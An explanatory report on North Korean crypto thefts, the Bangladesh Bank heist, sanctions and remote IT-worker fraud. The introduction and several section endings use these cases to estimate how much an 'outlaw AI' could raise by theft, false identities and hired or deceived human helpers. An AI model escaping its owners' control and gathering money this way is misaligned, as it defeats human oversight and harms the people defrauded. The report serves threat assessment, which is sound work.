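# North Korean cryptocurrency theft as a precedent for how much an outlaw AI could raise

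## What do the sanctions block, and how does cryptocurrency work?

North Korea is a nuclear-armed one-party state, and United Nations and American sanctions have cut it off from most of the world's banks. American investigators also hold it responsible for the largest known thefts of cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send each other over the internet without a bank. On 30 October 2026 Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that attackers had withdrawn about $6.3 billion. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026) puts the amount stolen at nearly 20% of the country's estimated annual output. North Korea has consistently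 denied sponsoring such thefts, according to Helsinki Times' *Binance loses $6.3 billion in record crypto hack linked to North Korea*.

North Korea has become very good at getting money abroad even though it can hardly open a bank account there. This makes it a natural comparison for an outlaw AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any lawful owner and seeks money for its own ends. Such a system would have no passport, company registration or legal standing to sign a contract, so a bank that checks its customers would turn it away, as banks do North Korea. Holding cryptocurrency involves no such check and requires only the ability to store a number and send a message. But North Korea also has embassies, citizens it can send abroad, and territory where its hackers are safe from arrest, and an outlaw AI would have none of these unless it hired or deceived people. North Korea's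 record is therefore good evidence that exclusion from banking does not limit how much a capable thief can take, but much weaker evidence that an AI could take as much.

### What the United Nations forbids

The Security Council has unanimously adopted nine major sanctions resolutions on North Korea since 2006, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The early ones dealt mainly with weapons, luxury goods and the assets of listed people and firms. The five adopted between March 2016 and December 2017 targeted the country's ordinary trade and its banks.

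Paragraph 33 of Resolution 2270 is the decisive passage on money. Its text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). It required states to forbid their banks from having correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, in which one bank keeps an account with another so that it can make payments through it. States also had to end existing relationships within ninety days. The only exceptions were relationships that a Council committee had approved in advance. Earlier rules had barred these accounts only where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a link to the nuclear or missile programmes, according to The Daily Signal's *What's Behind New UN Sanctions on North Korea*.

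Resolution 2321, adopted nine months later, limited each North Korean embassy and each accredited diplomat to one bank account in the host country. It also required states to expel anyone they found to be working for a North Korean bank. Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375* points out that the resolution widened the ban on financing from money that might help the weapons programmes to public and private financial support for trade with North Korea in general.

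| Resolution | What prompted it | Trade | Money and labour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (2 March 2016) | Nuclear test and rocket launch | Bans exports of gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earths; bans coal and iron exports, with an exemption for "livelihood purposes"; bans sales of aviation fuel to North Korea | Ends correspondent banking; closes North Korean bank branches abroad | United Nations |
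| 2321 (30 November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Caps coal exports at about $401 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever is lower; bans copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues | Limits diplomats' bank accounts; bans financing of trade | Rathbone and Jeydel |
| 2371 (5 August 2017) | Two long-range missile tests | Bans all exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood | Sanctions the Foreign Trade Bank; bars new joint ventures and additional workers abroad | Arms Control Association |
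| 2375 (11 September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Bans textile exports; caps refined oil imports at 2 million barrels a year | Bans joint ventures altogether; stops new work permits | Arms Control Association |
| 2397 (22 December 2017) | Long-range missile launch | Bans exports of food, machinery and electrical equipment; cuts the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels | Sends North Korean workers home within two years | Arms Control Association |

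It is uncertain how much income the sanctions destroyed. The United States claimed that Resolution 2371 alone would cost North Korea over $1 billion a year, but the Arms Control Association notes that some experts doubted this. If the American figure is right, the Binance theft was worth about six years of that lost trade, before subtracting the funds other firms froze and what the thieves must spend on laundering.

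### Why a bank abroad obeys American law

A Security Council resolution binds governments, which then have to make their own banks comply, and some do this more willingly than others. American sanctions reach further because so much of the world's business is done in dollars.

Suppose a company in Malaysia owes dollars to a supplier in Dubai. Neither company's bank has an account at the American central bank, so both banks keep correspondent accounts with a bank in New York. The New York bank makes the payment by moving dollars from the Malaysian bank's account to the Dubai bank's. Both companies are outside the United States, but the payment passes through an American bank, which is bound by American law. *Understanding North Korea sanctions*, a guide from the sanctions blog One Free Korea, explains that this is why blocking orders fall mostly on dollar payments.

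Two US Treasury offices use this position. One, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), protects the banking system from money laundering. Its *Imposition of Special Measure Against North Korea* (2016) forbade American banks to hold correspondent accounts for North Korean banks, though by then no North Korean bank had such an account directly. More importantly, the rule forbids American banks to process a payment for a foreign bank's account if a North Korean financial institution is involved, and requires them to take reasonable steps to detect such payments.

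The other office is the Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, which runs the sanctions lists. OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions* sets out two presidential orders. Executive Order 13722, of 2016, blocks all property of the North Korean government and its ruling party. An American bank holding their money must hold on to it rather than pay it out or send it back. (Private individuals may still send up to $5,000 a year in personal remittances.) Executive Order 13810, of September 2017, also covers foreign banks. If a foreign bank knowingly handles a significant transaction connected with trade with North Korea, or one on behalf of certain blocked persons, the Treasury can restrict or close its correspondent accounts in the United States, or block its property.

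Lawyers call these penalties secondary sanctions because they fall on outsiders who deal with the target. Rathbone and Jeydel judged them the broadest the United States had ever issued. Congress then reduced the Treasury's discretion with a 2019 law, which OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions Regulations* (2020) put into effect. Under that law, the Treasury must impose sanctions on any foreign bank it finds has knowingly provided significant financial services to North Korea's listed persons since 18 April 2020.

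For a bank in Malaysia or Dubai, losing access to dollars would damage most of its business, and no North Korean customer is worth that. The bank may therefore refuse such a customer even when the payment is in another currency and doesn't pass through New York.

All this depends on the bank knowing who the customer is. FinCEN reported that North Korean front companies, often registered by people who were not North Korean, had made payments through correspondent accounts in the United States and Europe. Sanctions made banking slow, expensive and risky for North Korea, but not impossible.

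### Keys, wallets and exchanges

The inventors of cryptocurrency wanted money that no government or large business could supervise (Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*). They replaced the bank's ledger with a blockchain, a list of transactions that thousands of computers each keep in full. New transactions go onto the list in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link, and the other computers would reject the change.

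An account on this ledger is an address, a string of letters and digits. Whoever has the address's private key, a secret number, can spend from it. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest blockchains, the private key *k* is chosen at random from roughly 10⁷⁷ possible numbers. Wallet software uses it to compute a public key, *K* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve and the multiplication follows the curve's rules. The address is typically a shortened fingerprint of *K*. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *k* from *K*. Anyone can generate as many keys and addresses as they like on their own computer, without giving a name.

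Most people prefer not to look after a secret number, so they use an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for its customers and usually keeps their coins. The balance a customer sees is an entry in the company's database, and the company holds the keys. An exchange that follows the rules checks its customers' identities, as a bank does. It also keeps many people's money behind a small number of keys. Binance reported 335 million registered users and about $162.8 billion in custody in its annual report for 2025, according to Helsinki Times.

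Exchanges divide these holdings between hot and cold wallets. A hot wallet is connected to the internet and pays out daily withdrawals. A cold wallet keeps its keys offline and holds the reserves, which staff use to top up the hot wallet. Large reserves often sit in a multisignature wallet, which requires approval from several key holders, say any three out of five, so a thief with only one key can't move the funds. This protection is limited because the approvers rely on a screen to show them what they are approving. In the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the company's own engineers signed a transaction that gave the thieves control of a cold wallet, according to samczsun's *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*.

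### Programs that hold money

Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, store programs as well as balances. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold coins and release them when someone sends a transaction that meets the contract's conditions. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is trading and lending run by smart contracts instead of a company. To exchange one coin for another, a user sends the first to a contract that holds a pool of both and receives the second at a price set by a formula. A user can trade through a basic contract without dealing with staff or providing documents.

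Stablecoins are tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, and most are also smart contracts. The two big issuers, Tether and Circle, keep reserves to back theirs. Their contracts let them freeze the tokens at any address, a feature that bitcoin and ether lack.

A blockchain's programs cannot move coins on another blockchain. A bridge works around this limit by locking a coin on the first chain and issuing a matching token on the second, which can later be redeemed for the coin. Bridges therefore accumulate large locked reserves, which makes them targets. Thieves can also use bridges to move value between chains, alongside swap services and mixers, which pool coins.

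### One payment, from signature to confirmation

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben one ether, Ethereum's coin. Her wallet software writes a short message containing Ben's address, the amount, the most she will pay in fees, and a counter that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. It then combines the message with her private key to produce a signature, another large number. Anyone can check mathematically that the key behind Ana's address produced the signature for this exact message. Changing one digit of the amount would make the signature invalid. The check reveals nothing useful about the key, which never leaves her device.

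Ana's software sends the signed message to a few computers on the network, and they pass it on. Each one checks the signature and confirms her address holds enough ether. The payment then waits with others until one computer adds a batch of them to a new block. Ethereum picks that computer at random from those whose owners have pledged ether as a deposit, whereas on Bitcoin the computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The rest of the network checks the block and adds it to the ledger. Ben's address now holds one more ether, and the payment has its first confirmation.

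Each block added after a Bitcoin payment makes the payment harder to erase, because an attacker would have to rebuild the payment's block and every later one faster than everyone else is adding new ones. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and recipients of large sums have traditionally waited for six blocks before treating a payment as final. Ethereum is quicker, and operators whose computers approve two conflicting versions of its ledger lose part of their deposits.

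The only test in this sequence was whether the signature was valid, so nobody asked who Ana was or whether the key was hers. A thief can produce a valid signature by stealing the key, tricking the owner into signing, or taking over the system that signs for the owner. Binance says it has seen no evidence that its private keys leaked, but the attackers still produced valid signatures, according to the tracing firm TRM Labs, as relayed by Computer Crime Research Center.

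Anyone can read the ledger, so thefts are visible to everyone. According to samczsun, when more than $1 billion left Bybit's cold wallet, a group of volunteer security researchers watched it go to a brand-new address and established within minutes that the transfer wasn't routine. Anyone can follow stolen coins from address to address in the same way, for years if necessary, but the ledger doesn't record who owns each address. Thieves can also use the ledger to look up which addresses hold the most.

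The other consequence is that most transfers cannot be undone. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, at least while the money is still in an account at that bank or a cooperating one. Bitcoin and Ethereum have no operator with that power. The best-known exception dates from 2016, when most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the coins a hacker had drained from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority kept using the old ledger, which still exists as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

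Stablecoins are the practical exception because the companies that issue them can freeze them. A freeze does not reverse the theft, but it stops the thief from moving the tokens. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report that Circle, Tether and other companies froze about $3 billion after the Binance theft, but the hackers had already moved $2.4 billion "beyond any issuer's reach", in TRM's words. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so a thief holding stablecoins has a strong reason to exchange them for one or the other before a freeze.

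## Why did North Korea move from robbing banks to robbing cryptocurrency firms?

North Korean hackers robbed banks before they turned to cryptocurrency. Their biggest bank theft was in February 2016, when they tried to transfer about $951 million from an account belonging to Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. By 2017 they were also breaking into cryptocurrency exchanges. A common explanation for the move is that sanctions pushed them into it. If so, North Korea's choice is a poor guide to what other thieves would do. But if they moved because stolen cryptocurrency is easier to keep than stolen bank money, an outlaw AI would have the same reason to prefer it.

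### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank keeps dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It tells the New York Fed whom to pay by sending messages over SWIFT, a network that banks use for payment instructions. If a thief sends a properly authenticated order from the right computer in Dhaka, it looks the same to the New York Fed as an order from the bank's own staff.

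The most detailed public account of the break-in is Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), a sworn statement by an FBI agent. It dates the hackers' first research on Bangladeshi banks to October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they emailed sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant, with a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file within four weeks. By March the hackers had installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return, and disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted communication. In May somebody opened bank accounts in the Philippines in the names of fictitious people, nine months before the hackers needed them.

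The hackers reached the bank's SWIFT system on 29 January 2016. One of their login attempts used the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account on that system. Shields takes this as a slip by people running several break-ins at once. The hackers also used malware to interfere with the confirmations and database records that would have shown the bank's staff the outgoing transfers.

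The hackers timed the theft around bank closures. According to samczsun, they sent the orders on a Thursday evening in Dhaka, when Bangladesh Bank had closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend but New York was starting work. When Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft and tried to alert the receiving bank in Manila, that bank had closed for a long weekend over Chinese New Year.

Bangladesh Chronicle's *Reserve heist* counts 35 payment orders, while samczsun counts 36. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million in total. According to The Daily Star's *'One step closer' to recovering stolen funds*, $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, and the other $20 million was bound for the Shalika Foundation, an organisation in Sri Lanka.

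Luck had a lot to do with stopping the other 30 orders. Reuters reported in July 2016 that the New York Fed had at first rejected all 35 because they didn't name the intermediary banks. The hackers corrected the orders and sent them again, and five went through. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions over Iran. A sanctions filter flagged the coincidental match, which helped trigger the review that stopped the rest.

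The Sri Lankan payment failed too. Shields credits the recipient bank with stopping it. Press reports at the time also said that Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, queried the payment because the hackers had misspelled "Foundation".

In Manila, the launderers moved the $81 million through several bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junket operators, which bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos, so investigators largely lost track of the money at the casinos.

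### What Bangladesh has got back

Bangladesh recovered the $20 million from Sri Lanka but less than a fifth of the $81 million. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reported in January 2026 that $68,000 had come back through RCBC and about $14 million by other means. bdnews24's Bangla report on the case's hundredth postponement (2026) rounds the returned money to $15 million, which came from a casino owner, and reports that $66.4 million was still missing in late November 2026.

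The bank has spent over seven years suing for the rest. It filed a case in a federal court in Manhattan in 2019, lost in March 2020, and started again in a New York state court. That court dismissed the case against Bloomberry, a casino company, in April 2022 for lack of jurisdiction, according to Inquirer's *Bangladesh loses NY lawsuit vs Bloomberry*. An appeal court threw out three of the claims against RCBC in February 2024 but let the case continue, according to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024).

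Bangladesh Bank has won the right to pursue its claims but has not won a judgment for the money. Lawyers were still questioning witnesses in late 2025, according to *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026), an order by Masley, the judge in the case. In April 2026 Masley was still deciding which documents to keep from the public.

A court in Dhaka went further on 18 September 2025 and ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC*. But the head of the police investigation conceded that nobody had yet seized anything, according to bdnews24's *Reserve theft* (2025). RCBC's assets are mostly outside Bangladesh, so the order will have little effect unless foreign authorities enforce it.

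The criminal case in Bangladesh is slower still. On 25 November 2026 the police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December. The police have, however, drafted a charge sheet that names 64 people and institutions, ten of them Bangladeshi. According to Ajker Patrika's Bangla report on the draft, the police allege that bank staff opened a malicious link on the day of the theft and went home without securing the system. Even if that is true, the FBI's evidence suggests the hackers had by then been inside the network for almost a year.

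### Other banks, cash machines and WannaCry

The same hackers broke into a bank in Vietnam, another in the Philippines, and others in Africa and Southeast Asia, according to Shields. They sent fraudulent SWIFT messages from the Vietnamese bank in December 2015, two months before the Bangladesh theft. They transferred nothing from the Philippine bank. Some other victims detected the intruders before any money left or got the transfers reversed. In October 2017 hackers whom American prosecutors later tied to North Korea sent about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, and the bank recovered nearly all of it.

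FASTCash, which an American government alert described in October 2018, was a way around the banks that kept stopping these payments. When someone uses a card at a cash machine, the machine sends a request to the issuing bank for approval. The hackers tampered with the computers that handle these requests so that the computers approved withdrawals the accounts could not cover. In one operation in 2017, accomplices withdrew cash in more than 30 countries at once. American prosecutors say that BankIslami, a Pakistani bank, lost $6.1 million in October 2018. Cash is hard to recall, but accomplices have to collect it by hand, and each machine holds a limited amount.

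The hackers also tried extortion. In May 2017 they released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself and encrypted their files, and demanded $300 or more in bitcoin to unlock them. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and did damage estimated in the billions of dollars, although a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, activated a built-in off switch within eight hours, according to samczsun. The ransom payments, which are visible on bitcoin's public ledger, came to roughly 52 bitcoin, worth about $140,000 when somebody emptied the addresses in August 2017. The Manila accounts had received more than 500 times as much. WannaCry raised less than a dollar for each infected computer, so a very damaging cyberattack can still earn little.

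### Robbing a bank and robbing an exchange

A bank theft and an exchange theft begin in much the same way, with a deceived employee and months of undetected work inside a network. They differ in what happens after the thief orders the transfer.

| | Bank theft over SWIFT | Exchange theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt the payment? | The paying bank, any intermediary bank and the receiving bank | The exchange, until it signs the transaction |
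| Who can reverse it? | The receiving bank, while the money is still in the account | Nobody, for bitcoin and ether; a stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens |
| How long does the thief have? | Until the banks involved are open and have spoken to each other, which took several days in 2016 | Minutes for the transfer itself; no deadline afterwards for bitcoin and ether, but a race against the issuer for stablecoins |
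| Who has to help? | People to open accounts, move the money and turn it into cash, all ready in advance | Nobody to receive the coins; usually brokers later, to turn them into ordinary money |

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank had full control of its payment system, but they received only 8.5% of the money they tried to transfer because other institutions stopped the rest. At Bybit in 2025, one signed transaction gave the thieves an entire cold wallet, and no other institution had to approve it.

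Stablecoins can be frozen, so thieves who hold them face some of the interference they would face from banks. Freezes after the Binance theft stopped nearly half of the stolen funds, a far larger share than Bangladesh recovered from Manila.

The need for accomplices matters most for an outlaw AI. To copy the Bangladesh theft, it would need false identities good enough to open accounts in Manila and people willing to carry the proceeds through a casino. Bangladesh Bank's New York suit names seven individuals and two companies as defendants, including RCBC. The court has not decided whether any of them is liable, but the list gives some idea of how many parties handled the money. Someone who steals from a cryptocurrency exchange can wait to find helpers until after they have the coins.

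### Did sanctions cause the change?

The dates don't fit a simple account in which sanctions caused the move to cryptocurrency. The hackers were researching Bangladeshi banks in 2014 and robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, a month before the Security Council ordered the world's banks to end their correspondent relationships with North Korean ones. They kept attacking banks for at least two years after that order. The first thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges came in early 2017, before the resolutions of August to December that banned most of North Korea's remaining exports.

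The ban on correspondent accounts also did little to prevent this kind of robbery. The stolen dollars left Bangladesh's own account and went to accounts in fake names, so no bank in the chain knew it was dealing with North Korea.

Sanctions better explain the scale of North Korea's theft than its move to cryptocurrency. The government needed foreign currency after losing its coal and textile exports, but it could get that by robbing either banks or exchanges, and in 2017 and 2018 its hackers robbed both. The threat of secondary sanctions may also have made money stolen from banks harder to launder. That could plausibly have encouraged the move, but the planners' own reasoning is unknown.

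Rising prices fit the timing better. Bitcoin began 2017 at about $1,000 and came close to $20,000 in December. The holdings of an exchange with 10,000 bitcoin grew from about $10 million to nearly $200 million, even if its security had not improved. However, rising prices can't explain why the hackers kept targeting cryptocurrency. Bitcoin lost more than 70% of its value in 2018, and the thefts continued. It fell by over 60% in 2022, and North Korea stole more that year than in any previous year.

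Weak security at exchanges was part of the attraction. Many were young companies holding sums that a bank would have protected with guards and auditors. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, had collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoin. Meanwhile, banks were becoming more secure because SWIFT made a set of security controls compulsory for its users after the Bangladesh theft.

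North Korea's hackers had more trouble keeping the money they stole from banks than breaking in. Shields describes one successful intrusion after another, but other banks could stop the payments or send them back. Better security would not have given exchanges that protection. It also did not drive the hackers away, since they later beat Bybit's multisignature cold wallet, a much stronger defence than most exchanges had in 2017.

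The best explanation is therefore that sanctions gave North Korea a strong reason to steal, the 2017 boom made exchanges worth robbing, and the hackers stayed because nobody could take most of the coins back by reversing a payment. Other thieves have that last advantage too. In August 2016, a technology entrepreneur living in the United States stole about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth around $70 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. He had ordinary access to banks and was not under sanctions.

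## Who does the work, and what do the remote IT workers earn?

North Korea makes money online through a small number of hackers who steal cryptocurrency and two or three thousand programmers who hold remote technology jobs under false identities and send most of their pay home. The programmers' work, known as the IT-worker scheme, brings in much less than the thefts, but it is easier to study because American courts have convicted some of the helpers and an outsider has leaked one team's accounts. It also gives some idea of what an outlaw AI could earn by working for employers who don't know who they are paying.

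### The hacking units

The fullest public account of the organisation is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team (MSMT) is a group of eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that monitors the sanctions now that the United Nations' expert panel has disbanded. Much of the report's evidence is intelligence from those governments, which outsiders cannot check, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates it among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's hacking.

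North Korea's most capable hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service. One of its units, the 110 Research Institute, runs four hacking groups that mostly raise money. Another, the 63 Research Center, mainly spies on foreign officials, journalists and researchers. A third, Office 970, steals military technology and has extorted money from American hospitals.

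The bureau formed a special team to steal cryptocurrency in 2016 or 2017, after other units had shown that they could rob banks. The MSMT now treats that team as two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. It lists 40 thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 that it attributes to North Korea with high confidence. Adding them up by group gives these totals:

| Group | Thefts | Total stolen | Largest theft |
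|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 14 | $2,582 million | Bybit, $1,460 million |
| CryptoCore | 7 | $82 million | NFPrompt, $36 million |
| Citrine Sleet | 1 | $50 million | Radiant Capital, $50 million |
| IT workers | 10 | $23 million | DeltaPrime, $6 million |
| North Korean, group unknown | 8 | $100 million | SwissBorg, $42 million |

TraderTraitor took 91% of the money. IT workers carried out a quarter of the thefts but took less than 1% of it.

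### Why "Lazarus Group" is a misleading name

Journalists often use the name "Lazarus Group" for almost any North Korean hacking. According to samczsun, the security firm Novetta identified a group by that name in 2016 while studying the 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures. The MSMT uses the name only for the four groups in the 110 Research Institute. The broader use makes spying, sabotage and theft look like the work of one team, and it hides how much of the money comes from TraderTraitor.

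More precise names have problems too. Security companies each invent their own, so TraderTraitor is also called Jade Sleet and UNC4899. Specialists also disagree about which group carried out which theft. samczsun attributes the theft from the exchange Rain to TraderTraitor, while the MSMT attributes it to CryptoCore, and they also name different groups for the Bangladesh Bank theft. Investigators can generally attribute a theft to North Korea more reliably than to a specific unit.

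### Who employs the IT workers?

samczsun describes the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the missile and nuclear programmes, as the main source of IT workers. That is roughly right but too simple. According to the MSMT, the department's 313 General Bureau does run more IT-worker companies than any other body. But the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry, the secret police and the Reconnaissance General Bureau have teams too, and so does Office 39, which raises money for the leadership.

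Each of these bodies keeps part of what its teams earn and can spend it on its own projects. For example, the Munitions Industry Department's Ryugyong Technology Company had programmers in China who worked for foreign companies under false names, and its staff also tried to buy propellers, batteries and cameras for drones.

### How are they chosen, and how many are there?

North Korea picks its best students for hacking and trains them at specialised institutions such as Moranbong College in Pyongyang, according to defectors and experts cited by The Straits Times. Connections may matter too, since the MSMT notes that the Moranbong graduates who join the Reconnaissance General Bureau often have ties to the elite. IT workers also learn on the job. On one team in Laos, experienced workers taught newcomers programming and English before leaving.

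Estimates of the number of IT workers vary widely. One government in the MSMT estimated that there were about 3,000 abroad and 1,000 at home in 2021. The UN Panel of Experts put the number abroad at between 3,000 and 10,000 in 2023. The MSMT's own estimate for early 2025 is 1,000 to 2,000 abroad, most in China, and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. Adding up its figures for each country gives about 1,600 to 3,100 worldwide.

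Some of the apparent fall is probably real. UN members had to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, more left during and after the pandemic, and better internet connections have let North Korea base more IT workers at home. But the MSMT calls its own count conservative, and the number may have grown since, because Russia expected 350 to 1,800 more IT workers in 2025.

The hackers are harder to count. The Straits Times puts North Korea's whole hacking force in the thousands but reports that TraderTraitor "may have only a dozen or so members". It attributes the TraderTraitor estimate to unnamed experts and doesn't explain how they reached it. The MSMT gives no headcount for the group. A dozen is plausible for the people who carry out the break-ins, but it may leave out colleagues who write the malware, research the targets or move the stolen coins.

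Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, says that TraderTraitor has some of the most experienced operators in North Korea's hacking programmes, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*. If the group is small, stealing billions of dollars takes only a few very skilled people. That would make an outlaw AI's task seem easier, but the claim that the group is small is too poorly supported to rely on heavily.

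### From false name to salary

An IT worker first needs an identity that a foreign employer will accept. Some workers steal one, while others pay an American quick cash, and sometimes a regular cut, to use theirs (Gerut 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). In 2023 a worker in Laos offered an American part of his earnings to use the American's account on a freelancing website. Other workers have posed as invented people with computer-generated faces.

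The worker then applies for as many jobs as possible. The MSMT describes one who ran at least twelve false identities in late 2024 and had some of them vouch for others. According to samczsun, less careful workers refuse to appear on video in interviews, while better-prepared ones use deepfakes, computer-generated video that makes them look like someone else. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told Gerut that the best workers have learned to look like "golden unicorns", his term for irresistible candidates.

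A new employer usually posts a laptop to the worker's supposed home. The worker is really in China or North Korea, so a helper in the United States has to receive the laptop, keep it running and install software that lets the worker operate it from abroad. The employer then sees an American connection. The FBI (2025) warns that some helpers know what they are involved in and others don't. A house full of such machines is called a laptop farm. In October 2024 investigators searched eight locations in three states and seized more than 70 laptops and other devices, according to HR Dive.

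The work is often genuine. One team in Laos did freelance programming for the same American software company for eight years. Workers often hold several jobs at once, and the MSMT found one who was working for at least three American companies in June 2024. Another became a senior leader at an American start-up, where he could pass work to fellow North Koreans, and commissioned up to $250,000 of work on the company's behalf. A minority steal from their employers or give hackers access to company systems. Since late 2024, workers who have lost their jobs have more often threatened to publish the company's data.

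The workers' pay goes to a bank account or a payment service such as PayPal, Payoneer or Wise, usually in someone else's name, and is then sent on to other people, many of them in China. Some workers now prefer cryptocurrency because payment services have closed accounts and held up wages. The hackers and IT workers also share bankers. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* announced sanctions on eight people and two institutions for laundering money from both groups.

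### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona between October 2020 and October 2023. She helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies and generated over $17 million for herself and North Korea, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea in U.S. IT job fraud* (Paganini, 2025) puts the number of companies at 309. Particle News reports that she hosted more than 90 laptops and sent 49 devices abroad, and that the scheme used 68 stolen identities. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison in July 2025.

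That comes to about $55,000 per company and $5.7 million a year. Roughly 1% of North Korea's estimated earnings from all its IT workers therefore passed through one house.

Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025), or about 1% of the money. Gerut reports two smaller cases that ended in prison sentences in May 2026. Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm in Nashville, and Erick Prince supplied workers through his New York recruiting firm.

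| Helper | American companies | Wages or revenue | Helper's fee | Fee as a share | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | Over $17 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Prince | 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Knoot | 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |

Help costs more than these fees because other people also took a cut. Prosecutors charged several people, including Prince, over the same scheme, for example. But American helpers have earned little compared with the money they handled, and they risked long prison sentences. Kejia Wang of New Jersey got 108 months for his part in a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 companies and raised over $5 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department. At least nine Americans went to prison for such work between the start of 2025 and May 2026.

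An outlaw AI that wanted salaried work would need the same kind of help, at least for jobs where the employer insists on sending a laptop. Chapman's case suggests that finding a helper need not cost much. It also shows that investigators could expose hundreds of jobs by finding one house.

### How much do the workers earn?

The UN has put the scheme's income at $250 million to $600 million a year, according to Gerut. The MSMT estimates $350 million to $800 million for 2024, slightly less than the year before. American officials tend to quote the top of that range, which it is better to treat as a ceiling. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives "nearly $800 million in 2024", and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives $800 million as the annual figure.

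In 2026, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency, published the contents of a North Korean IT worker's hacked device. According to the Thai news site MGR Online, the worker belonged to a team of about 140 people that earned around $1 million a month and had received over $3.5 million in cryptocurrency since late November 2025. The team ranked its members by earnings on an internal leaderboard.

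A million dollars a month divided among 140 people is about $7,100 each, or $86,000 a year. This is below the MSMT's reported quota of at least $10,000 a month per worker. A few people earn up to $100,000 a month, while others look for small jobs. The leak included an unsent application to a T-shirt company in Texas, offering to work 15 to 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, which would bring in about $2,000 to $2,600 a month.

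These earnings can be used to check the national estimates. If 1,600 to 3,100 workers each earn $86,000 a year, the total is roughly $140 million to $270 million. At $10,000 a month, which the MSMT also gives as the average for workers abroad, the total is about $190 million to $370 million. Even 3,100 workers would each have to earn about $21,500 a month to reach $800 million. The MSMT's income and headcount figures are therefore consistent only near the bottom of its income range, unless there are many more workers than it counted or a few workers earn most of the money.

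The leaked team may not be typical, since ZachXBT considered it unsophisticated. It may also have had other income, because the $3.5 million covers only cryptocurrency. Still, the evidence on individual workers fits the lower half of the MSMT's range better than the upper half.

The workers keep little of this money. They typically owe half of their income to the organisation that sent them, and they also pay the government, their superiors and outside partners. Some keep as little as 5% to 10%, which would be $360 to $710 a month at the leaked team's average income.

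Workers can earn much more by using false identities. A contract to supply 25 workers to a company in Vladivostok promised average pay of at least $1,200 a month, about a sixth of what each member of the leaked team brought in. Living abroad seems to matter less. The MSMT thinks workers in North Korea may earn about as much as those overseas, although they depend more on foreigners to get them jobs and pass on their pay.

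### Sanctions and warnings in 2026

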